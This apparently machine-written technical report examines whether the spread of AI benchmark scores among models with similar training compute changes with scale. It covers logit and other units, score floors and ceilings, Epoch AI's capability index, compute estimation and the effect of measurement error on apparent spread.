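# Does the spread of AI benchmark scores change with training compute? Modelling centre and spread in capability forecasts

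## What is meant by the spread of benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI models, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, a number between 0 and 1. People who forecast AI capability often plot these scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model. They then draw a curve through the points and use it to predict what a larger model would score. The spread of benchmark scores is how far models typically land from the usual score for their training compute. Most forecasts leave the spread out or assume it is the same for small and large models. That assumption can be tested against data, and whether it holds affects any estimate of how capable an unusually good model will be.

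### Scores against training compute

A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Because compute varies over many orders of magnitude, forecasters use its base-10 logarithm, written z here. Llama 2-70B has z ≈ 23.9, and an increase of 1 in z means ten times the compute.

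Plotted against z, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a simple reason. If a benchmark is far too hard for the models at hand, they all score near zero, and if it is far too easy they all score near 100%. Only in the stretch between does a more capable model get a visibly better score. The usual formula for the curve is

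score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bz)),

which is the same as writing logit(score) = a + bz, where the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1−p)). The logit turns a number between 0 and 1 into an unbounded one, and b is the gain in logit for each tenfold increase in compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated b at 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and held developer and release period fixed. At that value, a tenfold increase in training compute raises a score of 0.05 to about 0.10, 0.50 to 0.69, and 0.95 to 0.98, so the gain is much larger in the middle of the S-curve than at either end.

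A benchmark's floor can be above zero, since guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the research organisation Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored little or no better than chance. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute. The figures are dated, since the models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, but the pattern is typical.

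### Centre and spread

Suppose that five models score 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 on a benchmark, and another five score 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Both groups have a mean of 0.50. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.028 for the first group and 0.141 for the second, five times as much.

Quantiles also describe this difference. A quantile is the score below which a given share of models falls, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. Four of the five models in the narrow group score 0.52 or less, while the same share of the wide group scores 0.60 or less.

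Statisticians call the centre of a distribution its location and the width its scale. If the narrow group trained with 10²³ FLOP and the wide group with 10²⁵, a curve through their means would be flat and would miss the change in spread, which is the only difference between their score distributions. In real data the mean would normally rise too. Spread that varies with a predictor, here training compute, is called heteroscedasticity. A conditional quantile is a quantile among models at one level of compute. If the spread changes with compute, the gap between the upper and lower conditional quantiles widens or narrows as compute increases. Some of that change can come from the units alone, because scores close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

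### Four spreads that are easy to confuse

The "spread" of benchmark scores could refer to at least four things, and people often cite evidence about one as if it were about another.

One source of spread is luck in the choice of test questions. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers might have written, and a model that would get half of all such questions right will rarely get exactly half of a given 200. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the score is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the long-run share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For p = 0.5 and n = 200, that is about 0.035. A longer test reduces this standard deviation for any model.

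Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training the same architecture twice on the same data with different seeds produces two slightly different models, which usually get slightly different scores.

Spread can also mean the differences between released models with similar training compute. These models can differ in everything else, including their data, architecture, fine-tuning and the skill of their developers. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results, DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 0.21 and Llama 2-70B scored 0.25, each with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, while DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.42 with 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI lists standard deviations of 0.022 or less for these scores, so measurement noise cannot explain a gap of about 0.2. Mertens and colleagues found similar differences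 on a larger scale. Among the ten main developers in their data, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. With their slope of 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, a factor of 41 corresponds to about 1.27 in logit, roughly the distance between scores of 0.35 and 0.65. This difference remains after the regression removes average differences between developers and between release periods.

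Lastly, spread can mean how much a single model's performance varies across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from one overall capability number per model and looked at where the predictions failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, whereas several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This kind of spread can be large even if all models of a given size have the same average.

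The question of whether spread changes with training compute is mainly about released models trained with similar compute, because those are the models a forecaster has to predict. Differences between random seeds could explain part of any change. If identical recipes gave more erratic results at larger scale, released models' scores would vary more even if developers' methods stayed as similar as before. How much seeds could contribute depends on the size of these differences, because the variances of independent sources add. For example, if the standard deviations were 0.10 from differences in recipe, 0.035 from the choice of questions and 0.01 from seeds, the total would be √(0.10² + 0.035² + 0.01²), or about 0.106, only slightly more than the 0.10 from recipes alone.

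### What forecasts usually fit

Common forecasting methods estimate either the centre of the scores or their upper edge. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) is an influential example of the first kind. It covers 77 pretrained models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models built to one recipe at several sizes. The paper describes the standard approach as fitting a separate S-shaped curve of performance against log-compute for each family, because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Each curve is then fitted to only three to five models.

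To pool the families, they compressed the scores on eight benchmarks into a few summary numbers, called principal components. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variation between models and works as a measure of general ability. Within each family, it rises almost linearly with log-compute. They then predicted performance on harder tasks as an S-shaped function of the principal components.

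Using the ability measures instead of raw compute as the predictor improved the forecasts a good deal. On a word-unscrambling task, the mean squared error for the stronger models held out from the fit fell from 0.013 to 0.004. The square roots, about 0.11 and 0.06, give the typical size of a miss. But the curve was fitted by least squares and judged by an average over all the held-out models, and neither step models the spread. An average miss of 0.06 could mean misses of 0.06 everywhere, or small misses at the low end and large ones at the high end, where forecasters most want to know how large the misses are.

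The fitted lines for model families give some reason to doubt that the spread is constant. The slope of general ability against log-compute ranges from 0.13 per tenfold increase for OPT, an early family from Meta, to 0.58 for CodeLlama, and lines with different slopes cannot stay the same distance apart. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the gap between the lines for Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and the Falcon family grows from 0.06 to 0.34. But the lines for Qwen and Qwen1.5 converge and cross near 10²³·⁵ FLOP, so unequal slopes alone do not show whether the overall spread widens or narrows over a given range. Slopes also vary beyond these few older families. *AI Cartography* (2026) let the slope vary by benchmark, contributor, deployment and architecture, and found that the standard deviation of slopes was 94.4% of the average slope. That figure combines differences between models with differences between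 benchmarks, so it is not direct evidence that the spread among models widens on any one test.

Other forecasters predict the performance of the best models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, and contrast it with earlier work on average performance. When they forecast directly from compute, they keep only the models that no model with less compute has beaten, and fit an S-shaped curve to those. For their forecasts of agent benchmarks, which start from release dates, they also refit the curves to 10,000 resampled versions of the data to get a range of dates for reaching a given score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 capability units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. These ranges reflect uncertainty about the frontier curve, so more data would narrow them even if the models' scores stayed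 just as spread out.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, come closest to measuring the spread. They note that scores differ substantially among models with similar compute, and they fit an S-shaped curve to the 0.98 conditional quantile, the score that only one model in fifty exceeds. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they estimate this boundary at 0.54 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The boundary depends on both the centre and the spread of scores, and one quantile is not enough to separate them. If scores at a given compute follow a normal distribution, the 0.98 quantile lies 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. In that case, the boundary can rise by 0.10 because every model improves by 0.10, or because the standard deviation grows by about 0.05 while the mean stays the same.

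Statistical tools for modelling centre and spread separately have long existed. One is GAMLSS, a family of regressions that model the parameters of the predictive distribution directly as functions of the predictors (*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, 2022). No published study appears to have fitted such a model to benchmark scores with training compute as the predictor.

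### Demski's question

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, what happens to variance (the square of the standard deviation) as neural network training is scaled up. The question came out of a thread in which Kokotajlo (2020), in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, had asked about the consequences of the lottery ticket hypothesis. This hypothesis, which *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* traces to a 2018 paper by Frankle and Carbin, holds that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could match the whole network's accuracy if trained alone. A bigger network contains more subnetworks, and so more tickets.

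Demski thought the effect of adding tickets depends on how their quality is distributed. If very good tickets are hardly better than ordinary ones (a short tail), extra tickets bring slow improvement. If the tail is long, a much better ticket is always within reach, and results should stay erratic however large networks become. Extreme-value theory makes this more exact if we assume that a trained network is as good as the best of n independent tickets. For normally distributed quality, the best ticket improves roughly as √(2 ln n) and its standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√(ln n). For a power-law tail with exponent α above 2, the best ticket and its standard deviation both grow as n^(1/α). The spread should therefore narrow with scale if the tail is short and widen if it is long. A commenter, dsj, added that the number of tickets grows exponentially with model size, in which case even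 a short tail would allow steady gains.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, answered in February 2021 by pointing to a paper in which variance first rises and then falls as a network gets wider. He suggested that very large systems would therefore vary less. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports this pattern for image-recognition networks. But variance in that literature means how much a network's predictions change when researchers repeat the training on a fresh sample of data. It is related to the spread between seeds, and it could fall even as the spread between released models grows, because developers deliberately choose different data and methods.

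The writer Gwern complained in reply that people were using "variance" in too many senses. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), which Gwern cited, uses "variance-limited" to describe one way in which a network's error falls with more data or parameters. Gwern also doubted that an answer would be much use, since nobody could tell in advance which practical abilities a given benchmark gain would bring. That is a fair objection to inferring real-world consequences from a benchmark, but it leaves open how to forecast the scores themselves. Demski had raised a difficulty more relevant to the scores, which is that accuracy cannot have a long tail because it cannot exceed 100%, although the same results might have one on a logit scale.

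A forecaster who gets the centre right but the spread wrong can still be badly mistaken about exceptional models. Suppose two forecasts for next year's models both have a mean score of 0.50, but one has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the other 0.20, and a safety measure comes into force at a score of 0.80. If scores are roughly normal, the chance that any one model reaches the threshold is about 1 in 740 under the first forecast and about 1 in 15 under the second.

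## Choosing the units in which spread is measured

The spread of the same scores can grow with training compute in one unit and shrink in another, so we can say whether it grows only after choosing a unit.

### Why scores bunch together near 0 and 1

Let Y be the score of a model picked at random from those with a given training compute, and let p be the mean of Y. Since Y lies between 0 and 1, Y² is never larger than Y, and the mean of Y² is therefore at most p. The variance is the mean of Y² minus p², so

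variance of Y ≤ p − p² = p(1−p).

For scores from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across models can be at most 0.50 when the mean is 0.50, 0.22 when it is 0.95 and 0.10 when it is 0.99. It reaches this limit only if every model scores either 0 or 1, and real spreads are much smaller. But because of the limit, the spread in score cannot keep growing as models approach full marks.

A second result is more useful in practice. If x is the logit of a score, the score is 1/(1 + e^−x), and the slope of that curve at a score of p is p(1−p). A small change in logit therefore changes the score by about p(1−p) times as much, which gives

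SD(score) ≈ p(1−p) · SD(logit),

where SD is the standard deviation and p is now the score at the mean logit. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 and 0.0475 at 0.95. The same spread in logit thus produces about five times as much spread in score in the middle of the range as it does near the top.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean logit is −0.5 + 0.8(z−24) and the standard deviation of the logit is 0.5 at every level of compute.

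| z | Score at the mean logit | SD in logit | SD in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.049 |
| 24 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.118 |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.094 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The spread in score more than doubles between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and then shrinks to about a quarter of that by 10²⁸, while the spread in logit never changes. An analyst with data on small models only would report a rise, and one with data on large models only would report a fall. (The approximation assumes that the curve is nearly straight over the range where most models lie. Here all four values are within about 0.005 of the exact ones.)

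A change of units can also make the spread roughly constant. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is a function s(p) of the central score p. If we convert the scores to units whose slope at p is 1/s(p), the standard deviation in the new units is about 1 everywhere. When s(p) is proportional to p(1−p), the new units are logits. When it is proportional to √(p(1−p)), they are the arcsine of √p, a transformation statisticians have long used for proportions. Such units exist as long as the centre rises steadily with compute, so a rising spread is informative only if the analyst had a reason for choosing the units other than the result.

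Conditional quantiles are less affected by the choice of units. Any increasing transformation keeps the models in the same order, so a model at the 90th percentile stays there, and the share of models above a given threshold doesn't change. But the distance between quantiles does change, and this distance is usually what people mean by spread.

### Floors, ceilings and faulty questions

The formulas above assume that scores run from 0 to 1, and on many benchmarks they don't. Guessing raises the floor, and where the answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model falls short of 1. If g is the score from guessing (0.25 with four options) and c is the highest score a perfect model could get, the correction is

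corrected score = (score − g) / (c − g).

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes such a rescaling. It sets the score expected from guessing to zero and, for benchmarks with a known error rate, the highest possible score to one.

Correcting for guessing divides every distance between scores by the same number, so the correction alone can't turn a rise in spread into a fall, but it can when the corrected scores are then converted to logits. Suppose two models score 0.30 and 0.35 on a four-option test, and two better models score 0.70 and 0.75. Without the correction, the gaps in logits are almost equal, at 0.23 for the weaker pair and 0.25 for the stronger pair. With it, they are 0.77 and 0.29, so the weaker pair looks much further apart.

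Some of that extra distance is likely to be luck. If every model guesses on 200 four-option questions, their scores still have a standard deviation of 0.031, or 0.041 after the correction. About half will score below 0.25 and end up with a negative corrected score, which has no logit. DeepSeek LLM 67B's 0.21 on GPQA Diamond, for example, becomes −0.05. One remedy is to clip the scores, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives limits of 0.001 and 0.999. But if an analyst takes logits after clipping, the measured spread among weak models depends heavily on an arbitrary lower limit. With a limit of 0.001, a model at the floor is 2.3 below one that scores 0.01, and with a limit of 0.0001 it would be 4.6 below. Epoch AI also requires a model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the fit, which is a better protection because it keeps out models that no benchmark measures well.

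Faulty questions are harder to deal with, because the ceiling is unknown until someone checks the questions. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, which covers its collection of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. For the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch AI now assumes an error rate of 40%, which puts the ceiling at 0.60. Strong models would have bunched together just below 0.60, where p(1−p) is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Logits of the raw scores would therefore have shown models converging in mid-range, with no sign that the test was at fault.

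Tier 4 also shows how quickly scores can approach a ceiling. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. Both figures appear in henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but correcting the early score for a ceiling of 0.60 would raise it only to about 8%. The best models went from failing nearly all of these research-level problems to solving nearly all of them in fourteen months, and the spread in their scores could only be informative during that time.

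The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 right out of the remaining 41. Missing one more problem would have lowered Astra's logit by 0.72. For a model in the middle of the range, the difference between 20 and 21 right answers is only 0.10. Near the ceiling, a single problem can change a model's logit by more than the standard deviation of 0.5 in the running example.

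In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark at the opposite end, built from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They ran five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. The standard deviation of the five scores is only about 0.012 because the problems are too hard to separate the systems, so the small spread doesn't show that they are about equally good at mathematics.

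### Accuracy, logits and equivalent compute

Developers publish raw accuracy, safety thresholds can refer to it directly, and it is defined even for a model that gets everything wrong. Its weakness, apart from the limits at 0 and 1, is that it depends on how strictly the benchmark awards credit. Suppose a model must get all ten independent steps of a task right. Two models that get 50% and 55% of steps right will complete 0.1% and 0.25% of tasks, while two that get 90% and 95% right will complete 35% and 60%. The gap per step is five points in both cases, but the gap per task grows from 0.15 points to 25. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported a related finding by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023. Performance improved smoothly with model size on 25 of 29 measures and jumped suddenly on only four, all of them strict. That work was about the centre of the scores, but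 a measure that distorts the centre will also distort the spread.

Logits are unbounded and suit the S-shaped curves that forecasters already fit, but they exaggerate noise near scores of 0 and 1. For a score p on n questions, luck in the choice of questions produces a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n) in the raw score and 1/√(n·p(1−p)) in logits. With 200 questions, the logit value is 0.14 at a score of 0.50, 0.32 at 0.95 and 0.71 at 0.99. Near the ceiling, spread therefore tends to narrow falsely in raw scores and widen falsely in logits. An analyst who uses logits needs to subtract or model the question noise before drawing conclusions about the models.

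A deeper objection to the logit is that the data do not establish it as the right scale. When Ho and colleagues replaced their S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, the two predicted held-out scores about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0098 and 0.0095. The steps from 0.05 to 0.10 and from 0.50 to 0.55 are the same size on the straight line, but in logits the first is nearly four times as big as the second. The choice between two curves that predict scores about equally well can therefore change whether weak models appear to differ from each other more than average ones do.

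Equivalent compute expresses a score as the training compute that a typical model would need to reach it. If the curve rises by b logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a standard deviation of s logits equals s/b powers of ten. In the running example, that is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 powers of ten, or a factor of about 4.2. This unit is the easiest to explain to someone who makes decisions about budgets. The factor of 41 that Mertens and colleagues found is expressed in it.

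Spread measured in compute depends on the slope. If the slope fell from 0.8 to 0.4 at high compute while the spread in logit stayed at 0.5, one standard deviation would grow from a factor of 4.2 in compute to a factor of about 18, although models would be no further apart in performance. Slopes are also uncertain in practice. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain in capability per unit of natural-log compute at 0.20 for the Llama 2 family and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They had no explanation for the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. A gap of 0.3 capability units corresponds to a factor of 4.5 in compute at the first slope and 12 at the second.

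### A benchmark is a sensor

It helps to think of a benchmark as a sensor that only works over a limited range. A bathroom scale can't tell two feathers apart, or two trucks. If all the questions are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models sharply around that difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. Questions of very mixed difficulty give a wider range and less precision within it. Combining many such sensors into one scale is the idea behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version of the capability number that Ho and colleagues introduced. Epoch AI models the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

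score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C−D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope (0.21 compared with 0.08), so its scores change more with ECI near that difficulty. Between an ECI of 140 and one of 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If models had a standard deviation of 5 ECI points around that difficulty, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 26 on ARC-AGI. Comparing small models on one benchmark with large models on another could therefore produce a change in spread that comes entirely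 from the benchmarks.

The slope of the curve, αp(1−p), also determines how precisely a score measures capability, because the error in capability is the error in score divided by the slope. Suppose that scores on ARC-AGI scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05 at the midpoint and by less toward the ends, in the way Epoch AI assumes. A score of 0.50 then measures capability to within about 1 ECI point, a score of 0.95 to within 2.2 and a score of 0.99 to within 4.8. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the recent growth of the frontier at 14 points a year, so an error of 4.8 points is about four months of progress.

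Epoch AI's assumption about scatter is itself a choice about units. It sets the standard deviation of a score around its expected value p to 2σ√(p(1−p)), where σ is the standard deviation at p = 0.50. Beta regression, a method for data between 0 and 1, makes the same assumption in its simplest form. With σ = 0.05, the standard deviation falls to 0.022 at an expected score of 0.95, but it would fall to about 0.010 if scatter were constant in logits. Epoch AI's formula therefore implies that scatter in logits more than doubles, from 0.20 at an expected score of 0.50 to 0.46 at 0.95. The formula describes scatter around the score predicted from a model's overall capability, not spread among models with equal compute, but it shows that a constant spread in logits is not a neutral default.

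The index has two advantages for studying spread against compute. It is fitted without information about training compute, so it doesn't assume any relationship between the two. It also combines easy and hard benchmarks, so small and large models can both be within range of some of them. Epoch AI notes that the index has no maximum, but its scale depends on the S-shaped curve, and for any one benchmark an ECI point is a fixed number of logits. Measurement error is also uneven. Ho and colleagues thought their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, because few models had done well on them, and capability estimates at the top of the scale partly depend on those benchmarks. Epoch AI also takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, which could widen or narrow the spread if developers test large models in more ways than small ones.

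Time horizons are easier to interpret. The AI evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which the model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon grows exponentially with their capability number C, roughly as e^(3.69C), with an R² of 0.85. If that holds, a standard deviation of 0.1 in capability corresponds to a factor of 1.45 in horizon at any level of capability. The band of one standard deviation either side then runs from about 0.7 to 1.45 hours for models with a typical horizon of one hour, and from about 7 to 14.5 hours for models with a typical horizon of ten. The spread is ten times larger in hours but unchanged in the logarithm of hours, so the choice of unit depends on whether the reader cares about hours or ratios.

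An unbounded unit doesn't remove the ceiling in the underlying tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that even its enlarged task suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Estimates for the best models then depend on a handful of failures, much as a logit does near a score of 1. A higher success threshold makes this worse. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

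For modelling a single benchmark, the logit of a corrected score is probably the best starting point, as long as the analysis accounts for question noise and handles models at the floor or ceiling separately. The ECI is better suited to a wide range of compute. If a threshold is given as a score, the forecast should be in scores too, but the forecaster can fit the spread in logits and convert at the end.

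### Gaps between compute budgets

The choice between bounded and unbounded units is also at the heart of a dispute about whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Better hardware and algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by 3.92 a year, so the big spender's grows 14-fold. Their measure is loss, the error a model makes in predicting text, which falls with effective compute C as 1070·C^−0.155 + 1.7. The constant cancels, and the gap after t years is

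1070·(3.92^t·C₀)^−0.155 − 1070·(14^t·C₀)^−0.155,

with both developers starting at C₀ = 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, and shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. The big spender is always ahead, but both are approaching the same limit.

The paper extends this to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, where an S-shaped curve gives the same rise and fall. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the big spender's advantage lasts longer. The evidence from released models is weaker than the theory. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best models overall and the best within a fixed price range for use shrank. But with parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. The paper also expresses doubt that the argument covers models that learn from their own synthetic data or compete against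 each other.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three original authors, shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. If a measure increases with compute and has an upper bound, two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates approach the same limit, so the gap between them goes to zero. If the measure has no bound, then under mild conditions the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. A measure that grows as log log C leaves a constant gap, and one that grows as log C leaves a gap that widens forever.

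On the curve from the running example, the gap between the two developers shrinks in score but grows in logit. If both start at z = 24 and grow at the rates above, with z treated as effective compute, the gap in score is 0.18, 0.12 and 0.01 after two, five and ten years, while the gap in logit is 0.9, 2.2 and 4.4. Both series are correct, but they matter to different users. After ten years, someone who needs a model that passes a fixed test can buy the cheap one, whereas someone who needs a very low failure rate still gets far more from the expensive one.

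Fogelson and colleagues give several pairs of measures in which one can keep rising after the other has almost stopped. A chess engine's win rate against humans has a ceiling, which engines on cheap smartphones reached long ago, but its rating against other engines can keep rising. Accuracy per step and time horizon are another pair. If every step of a task must succeed and each fails independently with probability ε, the longest task that a model completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting the failure rate from 0.002 to 0.001 therefore barely raises accuracy per step but doubles the horizon.

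Both papers are about the gap between different compute budgets, which is a difference between two points on the central curve. Their results would hold whatever the spread among models at each budget, even if there were none, so neither paper is evidence that models trained with similar compute are becoming more or less alike.

The mathematics of bounds does carry over if we add an assumption about why models with equal compute differ. Suppose a better training recipe is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor, say four, at every scale. With an S-shaped curve, the spread then stays constant in logits and eventually vanishes in scores, as in the running example. But Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress brings larger gains at larger scales. If developers differ in how much of that progress they have adopted, the advantage of the best recipes will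 grow with compute, and so will the spread in logits among models with equal compute.

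## Preparing data on scores and training compute

Testing whether the spread of scores changes with training compute requires a table listing each model's score and training compute. Errors in either column add scatter. If the errors are larger at one end of the compute range, the spread will appear to change with compute even if the true spread is constant.

### Which models the data represent

The largest source of comparable scores is the Open LLM Leaderboard, to which anyone could submit a model with downloadable weights. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company that ran it, tested over 11,000 models from 2023 until the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The first version (v1), which has about 7,300 entries in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, is a poor choice for measuring spread. Zhang and colleagues found that top scores on all six of its tests stopped improving while it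 was still running, and that extra compute still clearly helped only on MMLU. They suspected that the tests were too old or that questions had leaked into training data (contamination). The second version (v2) has harder tests, including MMLU-Pro and the hardest level of MATH, and covers more than 4,000 models.

To include later models, Zhang and colleagues built Proteus-2k. It adds about 2,400 models with downloadable weights, released between April 2024 and March 2026 and scored with the leaderboard's own test procedure. They chose models partly by the number of likes on Hugging Face and partly by hand from well-known laboratories, so Proteus-2k over-represents popular models.

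The 809 models that Mertens and colleagues assembled at MIT also come mostly from the leaderboard. They added 87 from TIGER Lab, the group behind MMLU-Pro, to bring in closed models and very large open ones. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. Token counts came from model pages and papers, except for 16 models, where they came from outside estimates.

Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub is smaller and represents frontier models. Epoch AI prioritises leading releases from the main laboratories, adds some models because it has compute estimates for them, and tests only the chat version of each.

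None of these is a random sample of all models. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site in 2025, so even the full leaderboard covers a small, self-selected share. A more serious problem for our question is that the mix of developers changes with compute. Hobbyists, students and companies all produce models at 10²² FLOP, while a handful of companies produce nearly everything above 10²⁵. If hobbyists' results vary more, the spread in the pooled data will fall with compute even if it is constant within each group. Keeping only official releases from established developers reduces this problem but discards a lot of data, since only 122 of the 809 MIT models come from the ten main developers.

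### Calculating training compute

The formula from the start of the report, 6 × parameters × tokens, comes from counting arithmetic operations. A model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. If a developer goes through the data several times, the token count includes every pass.

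A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token. It was trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which overstates z by more than 1.

Some developers disclose their hardware instead. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates training compute in these cases by multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and by the share of that speed achieved in practice, typically 30–50% for large training runs. The two methods can give different estimates. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the token count and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware, a difference of 0.19 in z, and recorded the geometric mean.

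When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and finds the compute at which a typical model would get the same scores. Models with such estimates lie close to the curve by construction, so including them makes the spread look too small. This would happen mainly at the top of the compute range, where developers are most secretive. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how scores relate to compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

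As analysts usually apply it, the formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewards for good answers. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, The Decoder, citing an analysis by Epoch AI, reported that training a model to reason typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have expanded this stage since. Adding 5 × 10²³ FLOP to a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁴ raises z by only 0.04, but reasoning training can raise scores on mathematics and science by far more than that increase in compute would suggest. Two models with almost the same z can therefore score very differently if only one of them had reasoning training.

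Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem because the formula counts only the small model's own training. For example, Google distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Epoch AI notes that Flash's training therefore implicitly includes Pro's compute. Since developers distil mainly into small models, the extra scatter is likely to be greatest at low and moderate compute, where only some of the models were distilled from a stronger one.

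### Errors in compute estimates

Errors in compute look like differences between models. Suppose that the logit of a model's score is

y = a + bz + ε,

where ε is how far the model really is from a typical one with the same compute, and σ is the standard deviation of ε. The analyst doesn't know z and has only an estimate w = z + u, where the error u has standard deviation s. Substituting w − u for z gives

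y = a + bw + (ε − bu).

If u and ε are unrelated, the error adds b²s² to the variance around this line, making it σ² + b²s². In the running example, b = 0.8 and σ = 0.5. An error with s = 0.3 raises the apparent standard deviation from 0.50 to √(0.25 + 0.64 × 0.09), or about 0.55, and one with s = 0.5 raises it to about 0.64.

Fitting a line offsets some of this, because noise in the predictor flattens the slope. The size of the offset depends on the range of compute. Mertens and colleagues report that, in the MIT data, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If z is roughly normal, that ratio corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 in z. With that range and s = 0.5, least squares would give a slope of about 0.63 instead of 0.8, and an apparent standard deviation of 0.61 instead of 0.64.

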